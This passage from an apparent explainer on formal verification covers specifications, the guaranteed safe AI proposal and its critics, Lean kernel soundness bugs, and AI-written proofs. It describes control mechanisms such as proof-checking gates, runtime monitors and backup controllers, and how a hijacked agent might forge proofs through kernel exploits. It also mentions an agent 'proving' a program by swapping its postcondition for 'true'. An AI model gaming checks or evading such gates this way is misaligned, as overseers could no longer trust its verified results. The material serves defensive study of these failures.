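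One can also try to *prove consequences* that should follow from the specification. Trying to prove from `bothGone` that thesis.txt survives fails, which points to the missing frame condition. Trying to prove that the assumptions can be true would have caught Kimina's impossible 3ˣ = 5. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) uses automatic checkers to look for impossible assumptions and counterexamples in collections of formal statements, but reports that finding many defects still requires understanding the subject.

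A fourth method is to have two people or models write the specification independently and then prove that the versions are equivalent. If one wrote the budget condition with addition and the other with subtraction, the proof would fail, because subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at 0. Zhang and colleagues compared 183 pairs of accepted translations and proved in Lean that 113 were equivalent, including 67 with different wording. They found no proof for the other 70, which may or may not differ in meaning.

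Two versions can also agree and both be wrong. If the owner's instructions never mention fees, both authors will probably leave them out. Using two AI models reduces this risk less than one might expect, because different language models tend to make the same mistakes.

### Models of programs, sensors and people

A proof about a real system also needs an accurate model of it. The guarantees for the travel contract, for example, depend on the models of its booking and payment tools. A model of a computer program can be wrong even when the program's code is available to read. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude to model the code of Etcd, a database that keeps copies on several computers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the paper that introduced Raft, Etcd's underlying method. It passed every check but had little to do with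 Etcd's code. A model of ZooKeeper, a similar system, kept old votes in the record, whereas the real code overwrites them. The system models that leading AIs wrote scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the code.

A rough model can still help find bugs, because a developer can check each suspected bug against the real code. Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software packages, which led to 16 sets of fixes. An error in the model matters more when the search finds nothing, because a bug may be in code that the model leaves out. Tolmach and Klaus therefore recommend translating code into a model mechanically, by rules that can be verified or at least tested. If the model can run, developers can also compare it with the program on many generated inputs, as Cedar's developers do.

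Sensors have no source code to translate, so engineers measure how far off their readings can be. The proof about the car in a crosswind assumes that the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25. If dirt on the sensor doubled the largest error to 0.5, the bound on the car's distance from the centre line would rise from 3, which is the edge of the road, to 3.75. The proof would then no longer show that the car stays on the road, although it still might.

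People are harder to model than sensors. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest *nondeterminism* instead, where the model allows for a range of human actions without assigning probabilities, and the proof has to cover them all. The collision avoidance proofs treat the other pilot this way. But a wide range can make the proof impossible. If other drivers may do anything at all, no route is safe for a self-driving car, so its designers have to exclude some behaviour, such as deliberate ramming, and the proof does not apply to a driver who does it.

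### Harm, creditworthiness and other undefined terms

Some specifications are hard to write because the key word has no exact definition. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of requiring that a chatbot never offer harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the person who follows it and what happens afterwards, so defining harm would require a very detailed model of the world. People also disagree in borderline cases about whether anyone has been harmed. One could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but that would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network.

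"Creditworthy" has similar problems. Suppose a bank defines a creditworthy applicant as one who would repay a loan. The bank learns whether people repay only after lending them money, and it never learns whether those it refused would have repaid. It therefore has to use criteria it can measure, such as an income of at least 2,000 euros a month and no missed payments in the past two years. One can prove that a program applies this rule exactly, but the program will still refuse a reliable freelancer who earns 1,900 euros a month and accept someone who is about to lose a well-paid job.

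Such substitutes, or *proxies*, may get worse once people or machines aim for them. This is Goodhart's law, often summarised as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". If applicants know the bank's rule, some will borrow from relatives to avoid a missed payment, and a clean record becomes a weaker sign that an applicant can afford the loan. A small gap between specification and intention was enough for the agent that deleted every text file, and Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the AI system it constrains is good at planning.

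A specification can also use a neural network to interpret a vague word, as the travel contract does with its hotel ratings, but the network's mistakes then become part of the specification.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues, a group of 17 that includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want powerful AI systems to meet standards as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They call their approach *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three components:

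- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* provides a proof, or a weaker quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The AI system can remain a black box. The travel contract has the same structure on a small scale, with tool models, clauses and the Airlock's proof checker.

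They argue that testing cannot give enough confidence, because testers may miss a serious failure and a system may behave differently once it is in use. They cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4%.

The guarantee doesn't have to be absolute. It can be a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, and it can allow for errors in the world model. If a system provably meets its specification in the model, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps, then

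probability of staying safe ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, the system stays safe for 100 steps with a probability of at least 90%, but for 1,000 steps the guaranteed probability is only 37%. A system could therefore run for a limited time and then need new approval.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 and specifications from 0 to 7. For world models, a neural simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1, and a model proved to follow from the laws of physics is at level 4. For specifications, handwritten rules about limited properties, such as the budget, are at level 3, and level 7 would encode everything people might want in every context. One system can combine levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

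They also respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. Their main argument is that an AI system could be a serious danger only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require predictable surroundings. If so, accurate world models must be possible. But people may not be able to understand and check a model that an AI system can use, and the proposal relies on people being able to trust it.

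### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that such guarantees will not arrive in time for the threats that matter most. One of its examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not guarantee a safe landing, or even rule out a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. By those figures, missions with perfect software would still fail about 40% of the time.

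Biology is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to limit the risk that a machine for making DNA produces something dangerous. Dickson argues that precisely predicting a new virus's effect on people would require simulating a whole human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require data about its starting state, and Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to map a millionth of a human brain. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the task to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

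Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model can be imprecise as long as it is never wrong, for example by predicting only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. Researchers call such a model a *sound overapproximation* because it allows for everything that can happen and perhaps more. For viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any viral protein could interact with a protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. If none can, the virus cannot infect people, and showing this doesn't require simulating a human body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

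This is a large simplification, but it proves something narrower than safety. Dickson mentions that someone could use gene editing to insert a harmful sequence into human DNA, so the sequence would not need to get into cells by itself. A commenter on Dickson's essay defends the proposals by narrowing them further, to machines that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. Such a list is easy to specify, but it leaves out any pathogen that nobody has thought of.

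Ammann's second answer is to monitor the system while it runs. If observations depart from the world model, a simple backup controller takes over. The powerful AI may stay in control only while the backup could still bring the system to safety, so the proof has to cover only a short period ahead. A critic in the comments objects that monitoring would be pointless if there were really a guarantee, and calls the hope for useful overapproximations "risible". The objection to monitoring seems too strong, because the guarantee depends on the world model and the monitor tests whether that model still holds. But engineers also have to establish that the monitor will detect a problem while the backup can still help.

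The backup helps little against an AI model that manipulates people. Another commenter asks how anyone would build a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Ammann does not offer one, and instead proposes avoiding direct contact between people and the most capable systems. Ammann concedes that the approach is unsuited to making chatbots safe, because natural language is too open a domain, and considers it better suited to systems such as power grids and supply chains, where the science is well understood.

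Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them, and not one with a defect or a hidden back door. Ammann proposes authenticating the system cryptographically and using tamper-resistant hardware. This would identify the machine, but add the hardware and its manufacturer to the trusted base.

The two disagree about how much AI will help. Dickson expected it to help with proofs, but not to help much with models and specifications until it far exceeded human abilities, which would be too late. By 2026 this looked partly too pessimistic, since the newest AI systems translate textbook statements well. The results for Etcd and ZooKeeper suggest that modelling existing systems is harder, even when the whole system is software. Neither result shows that AI can build reliable models of biology or of people.

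### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple designed it to show that AI could run valuable physical systems, such as power grids, under mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers that verify its outputs.

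ARIA has since cancelled the programme's plan to train specialised AI models. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work to software tools for building models, specifications and proofs. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

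Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann sets out the revised plan of May 2026 and acknowledges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with critical software.

ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It has also invited further proposals, with awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The first projects on physical systems may finish their work. One team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry to build mathematical models of its supply chains. The whole programme runs until the end of 2027.

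This shift moves the programme towards the area its critics objected to least. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes the use of AI to write verified software but denies that it can replace other work on AI safety. Software is also easier to model than a virus or a voter, because a programming language can have exact rules. Ammann cites the precedent of seL4, a small operating system core with a machine-checked proof. It withstood sustained attacks by security experts in tests on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

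Even for software, a specification can fail to match what people intend. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to concentrate on checking specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore supports research on tools that help people express what they want and show them edge cases and hidden assumptions. It also looks for ways for people who disagree about acceptable risks to agree on a specification.

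## Errors in proof checkers, compilers and unverified code

A correct specification is little help if the proof checker accepts an invalid proof. The payment account's trusted base includes the kernel, any axioms the proof uses, the compiler, the runtime library that manages the program's memory, the processor, and the unverified code that reads the bills and contacts the bank. In 2026 people found faults in most of these layers, often with the help of AI models.

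### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof in Lean, produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

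The disproof was wrong. It exploited a mistake in how the kernel handles *nested inductive types*, which contain themselves inside another type. For example, a tree can be a node with a list of smaller trees:

```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

For such a type, the kernel generates an auxiliary type that stands for "list of trees". If the list type also took a label that its entries never used (a *phantom parameter*), the label would disappear from the auxiliary type, so the kernel would never check it. An attacker could put an expression there that breaks the typing rules and use it to derive a contradiction, and from that a proof that 2,005 is at most 2,000.

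De Moura explains that ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug because another part of Lean checks these parameters before they reach the kernel. The attacker needed a *metaprogram*, a program that runs inside Lean, to send the faulty type directly to the kernel.

Nanoda did check the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but wrongly accepted it because of an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted a field from a structure, nanoda did not check that the expression named the right structure. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the corrected version was about a week old when the Lean bug came to light. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

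On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a false statement and reported the bug. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later, and the release notes (Lean, 2026) date the corrected version to the same day. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) uses the bug to prove that 0 = 1 and advises organisations that use Lean for security-critical work to recheck their existing proofs.

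People who check only their own proofs faced little risk, since nobody is likely to build such a type by accident. A gate that accepts proofs from an agent is at greater risk, because a hijacked agent might try to forge one. For untrusted proofs, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator. The user writes the statement in a trusted file, and comparator builds the proof in a sandbox and exports it. Outside the sandbox, it then checks the proof with Lean's kernel, an external checker or both. According to Lean's manual, it also compares the proved statement with the trusted one.

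Patrick Hulin found another kernel bug with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it on 22 July. Comparator protected its users from this bug because a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel to exploit it. The Collatz bug could still be exploited after the export, so comparator caught it only when used with an up-to-date version of nanoda.

### The August bug hunt

Kernel bugs used to be rare. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its entire release history. In the summer of 2026, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to look for more bugs in Lean 4. De Moura published a second postmortem, on the hunt for soundness bugs, on 24 August. Three days earlier, Lean's developers had released fixes for three of the faults Selsam reported, each of which could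 lead to a proof of a false statement:

- *Remembered equalities.* The kernel kept a record of expressions it had found to be equal. If it had matched a with b and b with c, it then treated a and c as equal, even if comparing them directly would have failed. Its answers therefore depended on the order of the questions. A crafted input used this to create a recursor, Lean's built-in rule for calculation and induction, whose type did not fit its results.
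- *Data inside proofs.* When the kernel could not tell whether an expression was a proposition, it assumed that it was not, so an attacker could get around Lean's restriction on computing data from proofs. Since any two proofs of the same proposition count as equal, extracting 0 from one and 1 from another gives 0 = 1.
- *An overflowing counter.* Lean's runtime counts the references to each object in memory so that it can free the object when nothing uses it. With enough references, the 32-bit counter wrapped around. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make the kernel use memory it had already freed, and turn this into a false proof.

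Nanoda rejected both exploits that an OpenAI agent built from the remembered equalities. The counter fault did not affect it, because it does not use Lean's runtime. But it accepted the forged proof that extracted data. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean, Carneiro's checker, does not have that bug.

The same release required a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers. Bugs in older versions could make Lean's results wrong in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had included one of those versions.

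### Checkers with their own proofs

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes `lake check`, a command that exports a project's proofs and rechecks them in a sandbox. Its "paranoid" mode also runs nanoda, lean4lean and two new checkers, con-leche and con-ron, so a forged proof would have to get past every checker. The Collatz disproof showed that an attacker can combine unrelated bugs in a single proof, but each additional checker makes this harder.

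Con-leche is the first Lean checker written in Lean and proved consistent. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, started with a design in which the checker would justify each step of every proof in set theory, but the extra bookkeeping made this too slow (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). Con-leche instead comes with a single proof that covers everything it accepts. Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

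According to the theorem, whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, where types correspond to sets and values to their members. A false statement such as 2,005 ≤ 2,000 corresponds to the empty set. A proof of it would have to be a member of that set, so con-leche cannot accept one. The theorem addresses programming mistakes in the checker as well as doubts about Lean's logic.

Con-leche's proof assumes that its underlying set theory is consistent. It follows a model by Carneiro, whose earlier work showed that Lean is consistent if ZFC, the standard set theory, remains consistent when one adds any finite number of "inaccessible cardinals". These are infinite sets so large that ZFC alone cannot prove they exist. An assumption like this is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

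The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a kernel bug could in principle have let a mistake through. Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, which nobody has proved correct. Breitner therefore had an AI model translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, and used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. De Moura considers it very unlikely that Rust's compiler and runtime have the same bug as Lean's, so checking a proof with both programs gives strong protection against such bugs.

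The proof does not slow con-leche down. It checks Lean's main mathematical library in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. In November 2026, people used it to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Size is now a bigger obstacle. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million lines. Xena's author tried to compile it but ran out of memory until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. Another project has over 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current method of exporting proofs to external checkers does not scale that far. The payment obligations that a gate would check are much smaller.

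### Paulson's criticism and the case for stored proofs

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues that Lean's kernel does too much. In Isabelle and related systems, the kernel contains only a few basic rules. Developers build inductive types and recursive functions from those rules, outside the kernel, so a mistake in that work cannot create a contradiction. The work is tedious because developers must, for example, prove that a recursive function exists before they can define it. Lean and Rocq build much of this into their kernels, which is where the Collatz bug and several Rocq bugs arose.

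Paulson also objects to storing complete proofs for later checking, because they take up a lot of memory. Robin Milner devised an alternative about half a century ago. It makes "theorem" an abstract type, like the `Approval` type for bills, so that only the kernel's functions can create one. A program that holds a theorem then needs no record of its proof. On 30 July, Paulson wrote that he knew of no independent checker that had caught an error a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

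The events of August made that claim out of date, since nanoda rejected the exploits based on remembered equalities. People looking for bugs wrote these exploits as demonstrations, and nobody had relied on the proofs, but a real attack could have used the same method. Paulson's point about the size of the kernel still holds. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though fewer than some other systems, and recommends HOL Light and HOL4 to people who care most about soundness.

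De Moura defends stored proofs in response to a different suggestion, that Lean should restrict metaprograms. An attacker could bypass such a restriction by writing Lean's compiled files directly or altering its memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad proofs by itself, in its own process, and stored proofs make this separation possible. A gate needs stored proofs anyway if the agent runs on another computer, because the agent has to send something the gate can check.

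In practice the two camps have moved closer. Breitner has written a tool that builds any Lean inductive type from five basic ones and proves that the result follows the right rules, much as Paulson recommends. Other developers are simplifying the kernel's logic. Paulson calls Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, "the ultimate" choice for soundness.

### Axioms and placeholders

A kernel checks that a theorem follows from the axioms, so a bad axiom can make even a perfect kernel accept a false theorem. Lean's `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof, and it works by adding an axiom that can prove anything:

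```
theorem free_money : 2005 ≤ 2000 := sorry
#print axioms free_money   -- [sorryAx]
```

Lean accepts the theorem with a warning, and the second line lists the axioms it depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms. Some projects, including L4YAML, forbid all others. L4YAML's rules appear in NASA JPL's *Zero-Axiom Policy*.

An *axiom audit* is quick, but it can miss invalid proofs. It listed no axioms for the false Collatz disproof, because the disproof exploited the kernel instead. In a May discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a user pointed to an example where the list was empty although the proof used `sorry`.

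The list can also change for harmless reasons. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem about even numbers that depends on two standard axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and on three in the next release. The theorem means the same in both, but the newer release finds a different proof of a supporting fact. A gate that required exactly the old list would reject the proof after an upgrade, so it should check that every axiom on the list is permitted.

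Some axioms extend the trusted base. In the budget example, `by decide` made the kernel calculate that a payment of 580 euros fits the budget. The faster `native_decide` runs compiled code and records the answer as an axiom, so the proof also depends on the compiler being correct. Lean's main mathematical library does not allow `native_decide`.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a mismatch between a definition Lean uses in proofs and the corresponding compiled code. Researchers at the security company Trail of Bits found it in a function that extracts a slice of a text, while trying out a code-review method with GPT-5.6. If a program asked for one byte at an extremely large position, the definition used in proofs returned an empty text, but the compiled code returned the entire original. Ordinary calculation therefore proved that the slice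 was empty, while `native_decide` proved that it was not. The researchers used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

The kernel had worked correctly, and the axiom list showed the use of `native_decide`. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory error about three hours after the report and corrected the mismatch within five days.

### Compilers, runtimes and hardware

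The slicing fault could also affect a program whose proofs never use `native_decide`. A theorem describes the function's definition, but the computer runs the compiled code. If the two differ, the program can violate a property that was correctly proved for the definition.

kirancodes, whose attack on lean-zip crashed its unverified ZIP module, found another runtime fault in the same experiment. To store n bytes, Lean's runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, including some for its own records. The largest 64-bit number is 2⁶⁴ − 1, and adding 24 to it wraps around to 23. The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and then allowed the program to read a practically unlimited amount of data into them, overwriting other memory. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger this. The fault affected every version of Lean up to that time, and so potentially any Lean program that handled arrays of bytes.

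One can also prove the compiler correct, as CompCert's developers did for C. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and other C compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. As kirancodes recounts, they found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation steps, but some in the unverified part that first processes the source code. This is strong evidence for the value of the proofs, because Csmith found bugs in the corresponding parts of the other compilers.

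Proofs about software usually assume that the processor and memory work as described. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor was found to give slightly wrong answers to certain divisions. Memory can fail too. If a stray particle flipped the bit that stands for 1,024 in the binary form of 1,400, a record of 1,400 euros in past spending would change to 376 euros. The verified check would then allow another payment of 1,609 euros plus the fee, bringing the true total to 3,024 euros. Error-correcting memory can repair a single flipped bit, and rechecking a proof on a different type of machine guards against many processor faults.

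### Unverified code around a verified core

Even verified programs need other code to read files and send messages. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three systems in which several computers cooperate: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They tested the systems and reviewed their code, and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. Eleven bugs were in the layer that connects the verified code to the network and disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None was in the verified protocols. One of the tools could report that a program had passed when the prover had crashed.

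The payment program has a similar layer. If the code that reads an invoice turned "58.00" into 5,800, the verified check would refuse the payment as too large. If it turned "580.00" into 58, the check would approve a payment of the wrong amount. The budget theorem would be true in both cases because it is only about the number the check receives.

### The dispute over hpke-rs and libcrux

In February 2026, CE Labs and Symbolic Software disagreed publicly about what the word "verified" covered. CE Labs develops the cryptographic library libcrux, parts of which have proofs in F*, and hpke-rs, an encryption library that the messaging app Signal uses. Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in these two libraries and a related one. In the most serious case, hpke-rs numbered its messages with a 32-bit counter that could return to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. Encryption would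 then reuse numbers that must never repeat with the same key, which could let an attacker forge or read messages.

CE Labs replied a week later that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. It said one of the faults was in a fallback for a processor-specific instruction and another was in an unverified wrapper. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* objects that the reply never mentioned hpke-rs, and reports three errors in the verified part of libcrux. All three are in its version of ML-KEM, an encryption standard meant to withstand quantum computers.

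One error is in a formula for expanding compressed numbers. For a d-bit number x, the standard requires

(3329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ, rounded down,

but the specification added 1,664 in place of 2ᵈ⁻¹. If x = 0 and d = 1, the result should be 0, but the specification gives 832. The specification also omitted a conversion step during encryption. In both cases, Symbolic Software found that the Rust program was right and the specification was wrong. The third error was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, always fit in a single bit.

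A proof that the program matched the specification should have failed. But the developers had told F* to *admit* the relevant proofs, that is, to accept them without checking, much like `sorry`. The build settings also skipped slow proofs by default, including the proof of the false lemma. The project's status page listed the module containing that lemma as fully verified.

If Symbolic Software has read the build settings correctly, nobody had checked the proofs that were supposed to justify calling this code verified. Its three findings do not show that the code gives wrong results, however, so part of CE Labs' defence still holds. CE Labs closed Symbolic Software's proposed fixes as "not a good-faith attempt" to improve security, but Symbolic Software says CE Labs later adopted them.

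### Where each fault lay

The table sorts these faults by layer. It cannot show which layer fails most often, because people searched Lean's kernel unusually hard in 2026.

| Fault | Where it lay | What can catch such a fault |
|---|---|---|
| False Collatz disproof | Lean's kernel, plus a separate bug in nanoda | Several up-to-date checkers |
| Remembered equalities | Lean's kernel | An independent checker |
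| Data extracted from proofs | Lean's kernel and nanoda | A checker without the shared bug |
| Overflowing reference counter | Lean's runtime | A checker with a different runtime |
| Text slicing | Mismatch between a definition and its compiled code | An axiom audit for proofs, tests for programs |
| Memory overflow in lean-zip tests | Lean's runtime | Random testing |
| CompCert bugs found by Csmith | Unverified part of the compiler | Random testing |
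| Bugs in distributed systems | Mostly code between the verified part and the network or disk | Testing and code review |
| Repeated message numbers in hpke-rs | Unverified code | Code review, or a proof that covers the counter |
| Wrong ML-KEM formulas | Specification, with the proofs admitted | Checking the proofs, and comparing the specification with the standard |
| False lemma about 12-bit numbers | A proof that the build skipped | Running every proof |

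## The cost of producing proofs, by hand and by AI

Running every proof would have exposed the false lemma in libcrux, but someone has to write a proof before developers can run it. Until recently, experts wrote nearly all proofs about software by hand, which took far longer than writing the software. On some projects, AI models now write almost the whole proof, but people still have to decide what to prove and describe the machine the program runs on.

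### Proofs written by hand

The standard example is seL4, the small operating system core that Ammann cites as a precedent. Kleppmann (2025) reports in *Prediction* that seL4 had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, and that proving them correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. That is 23 lines of proof and, at 220 working days a year, about half a day of expert work for each line of C. At that rate, a proof for Cedar's production engine, which has 15,700 lines of Rust, would take about 36 person-years.

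The ratio is lower for CompCert, the verified C compiler, whose proofs are eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). The Cedar proofs are about 3.4 times as long as the Lean model they cover, but that model leaves out the parser and the optimisations. These ratios depend on what people choose to prove as well as on the program.

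Tolmach and Klaus say that experts spent years specifying what seL4 should do before any proof mattered. The proofs then had to cover every case the code could reach and state every invariant it preserved. These invariants can be much longer than a rule like "the total is at most 2,000 euros". In Atmosphere, a verified operating system written in Rust, one loop over ranges of memory addresses needs 149 lines of invariants.

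Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can do this work, and notes that it usually takes PhD-level training.

### Benchmarks for AI-written proofs

Early tests of AI models on such proofs used small programs. AutoVerus, a system using GPT-4o, proved 90% of 150 short Rust programs correct in the verifier Verus. An extended version, also using GPT-4o, completed 20% or less of the tasks on three real systems.

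*VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder benchmark built from eight verified projects, including operating systems and a storage system. Each of its 849 tasks gives an AI model one function or lemma from a project, with its specification and everything it depends on, and the model has to write the missing proof. Tasks average 947 lines, compared with 32 in an earlier benchmark.

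The best combination of model and agent completed over 80% of the tasks in an average of 7.2 minutes each. It also proved 83% of the 157 tasks from Atmosphere, which was unpublished when the experiments began, so the models could not have memorised those proofs. In the same project, the models proved 33 statements that the human experts had not yet got round to finishing. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 did better with a short prompt and access to Verus than with a detailed procedure written by verification experts.

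The short prompt consists mostly of prohibitions. The model may not change a precondition or postcondition, add axioms, or use `assume` and `admit`, which make Verus accept a statement without proof. A separate program checks that the model followed these rules. Without this check, an agent could "prove" the payment program by replacing its postcondition `total <= limit` with `true`.

These results concern only the search for proofs. In each task, human experts had already written the specification and split the larger proof into manageable pieces. The specification averages 496 lines, about ten times the length of the proof, though many tasks in a project share the same lines.

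A benchmark that includes specifications is harder to get right. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI systems to audit CLEVER, a test of writing verified programs in Lean, and found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. An agent that understands a problem correctly can fail if the reference is wrong, so scores on such a test may be a poor measure of ability.

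### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic and the verification company Theorem avoided most of the work of writing specifications by starting from existing tests. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for *fuzzing*, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes.

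A fuzz test is usually a short program that passes its input to the library. For a library that reads invoices, it might look like this in C:

```
int test(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    parse_invoice(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

A fuzzer runs this function on as many inputs as time allows. The corresponding theorem covers all inputs up to a certain size. The actual proofs are in Rocq, but in Lean notation the statement would be roughly:

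```
theorem no_crash (input : ByteArray)
    (small : input.size < 64 * 10 ^ 6) :
    exitsNormally (run program input)
```

Even with a limit of 64 MB, the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal exit means no crash, no memory error and no failed assertion. Claude proved that 239 entry points, which are functions like `test` above, exit normally.

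The proofs total about 180 million lines. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a compiled program of 18,000 machine instructions needs about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. Rocq checks the proofs, so nobody has to read them, which would take a person about 17 years at one line per second for eight hours a day.

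The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Trying to prove the code correct exposes such bugs because every attempt fails somewhere, often close to the faulty code.

This method scales because "the program does not crash" means the same thing for every library, so nobody had to write down what each library is supposed to do. However, the guarantee is weak. An invoice reader that turns "58.00" into 5,800 without crashing satisfies the theorem, unless an assertion in the fuzz test checks the amount.

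Claude went further with one library, proving that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. This is a stronger kind of result than the lean-zip theorem, which only relates the compressor to its own decompressor. Claude could prove this because the standard already existed.

### From RISC-V to ordinary computers

The libraries' proofs are about programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set, and about a mathematical model of that processor and of Linux. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run the same libraries on x86 or ARM processors and with a different C library. The bug fixes help those users too, but the theorems do not apply to the machine code on their computers.

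Moving verification from RISC-V to x86 means dealing with much more code, according to *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026). Even a simple x86 program linked with glibc, the usual C library on Linux, runs about ten times as many distinct instructions before its main function starts as a comparable RISC-V program linked with the smaller library musl. For example, the start-up step that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions, including four jumps, in musl's RISC-V version, but 316, including 45 jumps, in the glibc version for the x86 processor used in the comparison.

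Zellic and V12, two security groups, started work in mid-September 2026 and published a proof about full runs of an x86 program at the end of October. They believe it is the first of its kind. Among other limitations, the proved statement assumes one specific processor and an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and it allows the program to crash during start-up, before the main function begins.

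Leip separates work done once from work repeated for each program. A model of the x86 processor takes a lot of work to build and check, but every later proof can use it. Each new program needs only its own statement, which is much shorter than the proof. If this works as planned, the hundredth program should take far less work to verify than the first.

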